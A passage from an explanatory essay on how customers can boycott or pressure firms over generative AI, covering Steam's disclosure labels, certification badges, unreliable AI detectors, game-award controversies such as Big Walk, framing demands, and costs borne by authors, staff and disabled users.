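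Writers and illustrators gained nothing from the campaign, which had not asked for anything on their behalf. Many of those who quit ChatGPT moved to Claude, which briefly overtook it in American downloads. The switch made sense as a protest about the Pentagon, but it meant that a novelist's subscription money now went to Anthropic, which had downloaded seven million pirated copies of books.

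## Choosing a target, a demand and an end point

A customer who wants to act can start with the complaint, which narrows the choice of target. They then need to find out what a particular firm has done, and most of the evidence comes from the firm itself.

### What labels and badges prove

Valve, which owns Steam, requires studios that sell games there to describe their use of AI in a questionnaire. Its instructions, *Content Survey*, originally covered any art, code or sound made with the help of AI. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule to marketing and to material that players see or hear, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. A studio could now apparently use an LLM to write most of a game's code without having to tell customers.

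Valve's staff compare studios' answers about AI with the game before it goes on sale. The company said on 3 November 2026 that they check whether studios have disclosed AI properly, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). A reviewer may spot a hand with six fingers, but a finished game contains no record of whether a person or an AI made a competent texture, so Valve mostly has to take the studio's word.

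GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* found a disclosure on 41 per cent of the games released so far in 2026, and warns that a game without one may still contain AI work. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) puts the share at 49.9 per cent in October, up from 1.7 per cent in January 2024, so a player who refused every labelled game would now be refusing about half of new releases.

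Labels can also hurt studios that disclose more than they have to. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* describes a backlash against a studio that disclosed AI use but said people had crafted everything in the final game. The game probably didn't need a label under the 2026 rule. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, calls Valve's requirement irresponsible because it makes success much harder for developers. Labelled games do sell worse, so he may be right about the penalty. But in a survey of people who work in games, covered by PC Gamer's *Major industry survey*, 88.4 per cent thought Valve should make studios declare any use of generative AI.

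"Human-made" badges usually depend on the maker's honesty. Anyone may display the Not By AI badge if they judge that people made at least 90 per cent of the work. Polygon Treehouse, a small British games studio, offers other developers a free "No Gen AI" seal without inspecting their games. The Authors Guild's Human Authored scheme, which opened in January 2025, is somewhat stricter. The author signs an agreement, the guild lists the book in a public register, and it can act against someone who lies because it owns the mark. But the guild doesn't test manuscripts, and the certificate applies only to the text, so a certified novel could still have an AI-generated cover.

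Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models instead of finished works. A developer qualifies if it has licences for its training data or uses material that is out of copyright, openly licensed or its own. Fairly Trained reviews the developer's written account of its sources. None of the badges involves as much checking, but Fairly Trained still relies on the developer to tell the truth. The certificate shows that permission came from the rights holders, who may not be the people who made the works.

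Even a well-meaning developer can be wrong about its own data. Adobe advertised its Firefly image generator as trained on licensed pictures, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of the training images were AI-generated, some with Midjourney. People had uploaded these images to Adobe's stock library.

It helps to check what a firm's AI policy leaves out. Choice of Games' *We Don't Use AI*, from a publisher of interactive novels, says that the firm pays its authors and artists to make the work themselves and reviews everything they submit. Fiction Factory Games' *Policy on AI Refusal* says that the studio will never "directly" use an LLM to make anything, and deals separately with the sounds and pictures it gets from other people. This distinction is sensible for a small studio, which can vouch for its own staff's work more easily than for work it gets from outside.

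### Detectors and false accusations

Customers who distrust these assurances may run the work through an AI detector, but the early ones were very inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, and withdrew it six months later. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average the detectors classed 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, though they made very few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

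Some detectors have improved a great deal since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best commercial one made almost no errors on medium and long passages. But a campaign that checks enough books will accuse innocent people even with a good detector. Suppose 50 of 1,000 novels contain a lot of AI text, and readers check them all with a detector that catches 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. They will catch 45 authors and falsely accuse nine or ten, which is more than one in six of the people they name. At the error rates of OpenAI's old detector, they would catch 13 and falsely accuse about 86.

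People who judge images by eye also make mistakes. In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, a large art forum on Reddit, banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a picture they thought was AI-generated. Moran had painted it as a commission and offered to show the working files. A moderator replied that Moran should find a different style, because nobody would believe the picture wasn't AI.

Accusations of AI use and company denials can both mislead customers. In December 2023 a YouTuber accused Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*, of using AI for a picture of a dwarf. An artist had painted it, and the YouTuber apologised. In January 2024 the company insisted that people had made an advertisement for *Magic*, then admitted within days that parts of it had come from AI tools.

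To find out whether a work was made with generative AI, organisers can look for a credited artist and ask the firm to say who made it. Sketches and layered files are better evidence than an AI detector's score. Before organisers name an author in public, they should have an admission, documents or an account from someone who worked on the book, and they should give the author a chance to reply.

### How much AI is too much

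*Big Walk*, the game with under 0.1 per cent LLM-assisted code, is a good test of where to set the limit. House House, its small Australian developer, disclosed in November 2026 that its programmers had asked chatbots for help near the end of development, mostly with bugs in other companies' code. *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*, by Demonxz95, quotes the studio's example, in which the game ran 50 per cent slower for about 20 seconds at every sunrise and sunset because it was drawing shadows for distant objects behind the player. The studio's programmers couldn't fix this, and an engineer at Unity, which makes the underlying software, concluded that what they wanted wasn't possible. A chatbot then suggested a fix, which the studio's programmers modified extensively. The fix was about ten lines long.

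This became a controversy because of a pledge by 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival (IGF), whose awards matter a lot to small studios. *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game'* (Plunkett, 2026) prints their statement of 9 November. They said they would not vote for a game that used generative AI "in any capacity". They made no exception for code, arguing that programming is also creative work and that AI developers had trained the models on programmers' code without consent. *A Tiny Bit of AI Has Created a Big Problem* (Hawking, 2026) reports that the IGF has roughly 50 jurors and that one signatory, the game director Sam Barlow, called *Big Walk* a "tricky edge case". House House had told the IGF about the chatbots when it entered the game, but Steam had not required a disclosure.

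Players reacted within a day. GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reports many refunds and negative reviews, although Demonxz95 notes that more than half of the reviews posted on the day of the news were positive. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the festival had not announced a disqualification by 1 December.

The Indie Game Awards, a different prize, had already enforced a ban on generative AI. In December 2025 it named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* Game of the Year and best debut, but withdrew both awards two days later. The game's studio, Sandfall Interactive, had declared on entry that it used no generative AI. But some of its artists had tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures, and a few of these were still in the game at release. Sandfall replaced them with the intended textures within five days.

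The organisers were justified, because Sandfall had entered under a published rule and, intentionally or not, given them a false assurance. House House broke no rule that existed when it entered *Big Walk*, and it told the festival the truth. Punishing both studios equally gives other studios a reason not to disclose their use of generative AI.

A zero-tolerance rule still has advantages. It is easy to state and doesn't rank a composer's work above a programmer's. It also stops firms from arguing for one small exception after another. Hawking calls asking ChatGPT a question "the thin end of a very thick wedge", and House House worried that disclosures like its own might help make the technology seem normal. The rule also suits people who want no part in training AI on others' work without payment, since they object to even a small amount of use.

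But hardly anyone can apply it. Microsoft and Google have built AI into ordinary office software, and a studio of any size can't know what every contractor typed into a search page. GameBusiness.jp reported that the organisers of the Atari Homebrew Awards, a prize for new games on old Atari consoles, called off their ninth edition in November 2026 because so many entrants used AI that they couldn't decide where to draw the line. Customers have less information than prize organisers, so they would find it even harder to decide.

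The alternative is to ask whose work the AI replaced. By this rule *Big Walk* is nearly blameless, since House House had already consulted its own programmers and a Unity engineer, and it is hard to identify anyone else it would have paid to write those ten lines. The *Clair Obscur* textures probably didn't deprive anyone of a commission either, because Sandfall always intended to have proper ones made, and a placeholder can be as simple as a stick figure or an orange square, as Fiction Factory Games points out.

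Percentages matter much less under this rule. If a studio generated the voice of one minor character, the recordings might make up less than 0.1 per cent of the game's files, but an actor would have lost the whole part. The anonymous website nogenaigames sorts games into "Uses Generative AI" and "Minor AI Usage", and its examples of minor usage are code debugging and translation, though a translator who has lost work to AI would probably disagree.

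One weakness of a rule about replaced work is that it depends on what would have happened without AI. Almost any studio can say that it couldn't have afforded an artist. Sometimes that is true, as for a student making a first game alone, but it is less believable from a firm that employed six illustrators last year and has two now. Customers can check the claim against past credits, job advertisements and what former staff say. The rule also misses junior jobs that a studio never created, which are one of the European unions' main worries.

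Someone who objects to training AI on people's work without paying them needs to know which model the firm used, while someone who objects to AI replacing workers needs to know who used to do the work. The number of lines of AI-generated code matters only in deciding whether a small use is worth a campaign.

### A demand and a condition for buying again

The players who asked for refunds on *Big Walk* had not agreed on what House House could do to win them back. The studio could rewrite the ten lines, but it would still have used a chatbot. It apologised, called its lack of an AI policy a failure and promised a more comprehensive one. A campaign with a demand ready might have asked that the policy give programmers a say, or rule out AI voices and art, and then ended once the studio agreed.

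The jurors did better in this respect. Kerr (2026), in *We feel responsible to push past defeatism*, reports that they called on the festival's organisers to adopt an anti-AI policy. The organisers have the power to adopt one, and everyone could see whether they had.

A workable demand identifies something within the target's control, and outsiders need some way to tell that the firm has done it:

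| Complaint | Target | Demand | Sign that the target has met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated covers replace illustrators | Publisher | Hire a person for every new cover | A named artist on every book in the next catalogue |
| Managers force staff to use AI | Game studio | Agree rules on AI with the staff or their union | A signed agreement |
| A firm's image generator learned from unpaid work | AI-using firm | Switch to a certified model, or use none | A current certificate for that model |
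| A developer trains on unpaid work | AI developer | Get makers' consent and pay them for new training data | Outside certification, with published terms for makers |

The last demand is by far the most ambitious, and a few thousand customers can't expect a leading developer to accept it. They might ask for a smaller step, such as paying a share of licence income directly to makers. A developer told to delete every existing model would have no reason to negotiate with its customers, since agreeing would leave it with nothing to sell.

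A campaign organiser might write to the publisher: "From 1 March we won't buy your new novels. We'll buy them again when two seasons of covers credit an illustrator and you have promised in writing to continue." Without the promise, a firm could hire illustrators for one catalogue and then go back to using AI. A sketch or a statement from the illustrator would settle doubts about a particular cover.

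Organisers should decide in advance how to respond to a partial concession. If the publisher hires illustrators for its hardbacks but not its paperbacks, they could lift the boycott on hardbacks, rewarding the change while keeping some pressure on the publisher. They shouldn't add a demand about audiobook narrators after the publisher has met the original one, or the next firm will conclude that giving in is pointless. If a union signs an agreement with the firm, a boycott on behalf of its members should normally end, even if the organisers had hoped for more.

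A boycott also needs an end date in case it fails. If 300 people have joined after a year and the publisher hasn't replied, the organisers are mostly costing novelists money. They should publicly call it off and try something else. People who were abstaining for their own reasons can carry on.

### Who else bears the cost

A novelist on an 8 per cent royalty earns $1.44 from an $18 book. If 1,000 readers don't buy hers because it has an AI-generated cover, she loses $1,440, almost as much as the $1,500 the publisher saved by not hiring an illustrator. An author who hasn't yet earned back her advance loses no royalties at first, but she may lose her next contract if sales are poor. The campaign would be asking one poorly paid creative worker to lose income over another's lost commission, so its organisers should consult the firm's authors before they start. Some may be furious about their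 covers and welcome the support.

A boycott can also hurt a firm's employees. A small studio receives about $28 from a $40 game, so 3,000 refunds would cost it $84,000, which might be a programmer's salary for a year. Managers decide who bears that loss, and they may cut the art budget before they cut the AI tools. The same refunds would be negligible for a company the size of Microsoft. Small firms are therefore easier for customers to influence, but the pressure is also more likely to hurt their staff. A warning letter before any boycott is an easy precaution.

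Some blind people rely on chatbots to describe photographs, and people who lose their speech to illness can have a synthetic voice based on old recordings of themselves. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) cites research on disabled artists who use generative AI to work in new media and to help with writing, and who think carefully about when not to use it. A rule against AI "in any capacity" would exclude these artists from a prize or a forum.

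It doesn't follow that disabled people in general oppose boycotts. Taylor and colleagues also cite an American survey in which disabled respondents had significantly more negative attitudes to AI than others. In 2024 NaNoWriMo, a charity that ran an annual novel-writing challenge, said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones". Disabled writers were among those who objected, some because they felt the charity was using them to excuse the technology.

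A campaign can exempt anyone who uses AI for accessibility, without asking for proof of disability, and lose almost nothing. The exemption should cover buying things made with AI as well as making them.

### Other ways to help

Buycotts harm fewer bystanders than boycotts. The European unions asked players for roughly a buycott, and Choice of Games is the kind of firm that could benefit from one. But the extra sales Goya gained from its buycott vanished within three weeks. A studio that pays an artist every month gains more from 500 people who buy each of its games than from 5,000 who buy one to make a point. Customers who commission artists directly don't have to rely on doubtful badges, since they deal with the artist and can see the sketches.

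Unions have won more than customers have. The American writers and performers who struck in 2023 got written limits on AI, while consumer campaigns against AI have so far mostly won apologies and withdrawn advertisements. Customers can support a union by giving to its strike fund, and a company's shareholders or large clients can press it to negotiate. This helps workers who have a union and an employer to bargain with, but does little for a freelance illustrator whose clients have each stopped offering work.

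Campaigns over the law can affect AI developers directly, as the Australian one did. In Britain the government had preferred to let developers train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. In its public consultation, 88 per cent of those who answered the online questionnaire wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's plan. People who answer copyright consultations are not typical voters. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option, though British creators still have no new right to payment. Even so, writing to a legislator doesn't reduce any author's sales, and a law would bind firms that no boycott could affect.

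Creators can also withhold their own work. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) define a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that a company has less of it for training and running its technology. Deleting work helps only if the company retrains or scraps the models already trained on it. Regulators can sometimes force a company to do this, though such orders are still rare. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete facial recognition models along with the customers' photographs used to train them.

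The main obstacle to withholding data is the number of people who would have to take part. If 100,000 illustrators each withdrew 500 pictures, they would remove 50 million, or about 1 per cent of the images listed in LAION-5B. CommonCanvas performed adequately with a small fraction of the usual data, so a developer would barely notice the loss. Vincent and colleagues suggest that a strike can do more if it targets a particular kind of data or recruits especially valuable contributors. The few hundred people who write well about repairing old tractors might have more bargaining power than 100,000 illustrators, provided that the developer hasn't already copied their advice.

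Withholding can at least protect new work. In 2025 someone copied about 12.6 million stories from Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site, and posted them as a dataset. The dataset did not include stories that only registered members could read. Writers who had restricted their stories this way lost casual readers but kept out that scraper. Tools that disguise a picture from AI are less dependable. Robert Hönig and colleagues, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), defeated several of them with methods as simple as enlarging the image. The notices against AI training in some novels do not stop scrapers.

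Artists' shared rules work on a smaller scale. In *AI Rules?*, Travis Lloyd and colleagues found that the number of Reddit communities with rules about AI content more than doubled in little over a year, and that such rules were most common in large communities and those devoted to art. These rules can preserve a space for human work and an audience for the people who make it, but they also require moderators to judge who is telling the truth, which is how Ben Moran was banned. The IGF jurors may have found a better use for collective refusal. Nineteen jurors, who control something that studios want, got House House to promise a new AI policy in about a day, with help from angry customers.

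Refusing may matter to artists even where it doesn't change what a company does. Of the 15 queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed, eight never used generative AI and nine disliked it. Taylor and colleagues describe the artists' refusal as a collective effort tied to the communities for which they make art. The sample was small and everyone in it had volunteered to talk about the subject, so it is weak evidence about artists in general.

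### Two customers and two purchases

Ruth thinks training AI on unpaid work is theft. Owen doesn't, but he objects when firms use AI in place of people they would otherwise have paid. Each has a $20-a-month chatbot subscription and is about to buy an $18 novel with an AI-generated cover.

Ruth starts with the subscription. She looks for a court finding or a certificate and learns that her chatbot's developer downloaded millions of pirated books and has no certificate for its current model. It now buys books, but it still trains on them without asking their authors. She pays the developer $240 a year directly and mainly uses the chatbot to tidy up emails, so she cancels. Switching to the free version would leave her benefiting from the same training and perhaps supplying data for more of it, so she also closes the account and deletes her past conversations. Many people forget this step. Vincent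 and colleagues cite a study of people who left the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. Ruth will subscribe again if the developer releases a model trained only on work whose makers agreed to it.

The novel troubles Ruth less than she expected. About a twentieth of a cent of its price goes to an AI developer, while $1.44 goes to the novelist, whose own books may be in the training data. She buys it and writes to the publisher to ask which generator it used and whether it would switch to a certified one. She decides to reconsider if the publisher ever sells its authors' books for training without asking them. She could also reasonably have refused the book if she couldn't bear to have the picture on her shelf.

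Owen asks who would have done the work he now gives to his chatbot. Nobody would have done most of it, because he mainly uses the chatbot to plan holidays and sort out spreadsheets. Last year, though, he also used it to translate a brochure for his small business, a job for which he used to pay a translator $600. He keeps the subscription and goes back to the translator. His $20 a month does help fund tools that other people will use to replace translators, and he could also cancel for that reason. But hiring the translator gives a displaced worker a definite $600 this year, which cancelling would not.

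He is stricter about the novel, because the publisher used to hire illustrators and has stopped. He first checks that the cover is AI-generated, and the publisher confirms it. No union or authors' group has called for a boycott, and the publisher would learn nothing from one missing sale. Owen buys the same author's previous novel instead, which has a painted cover and a credit for the illustrator, and emails the publisher to explain why. If the publisher's authors and illustrators later organise a boycott with a clear demand, he will join. Otherwise he will buy its new novels again once it has gone a full season crediting the people who made the covers.
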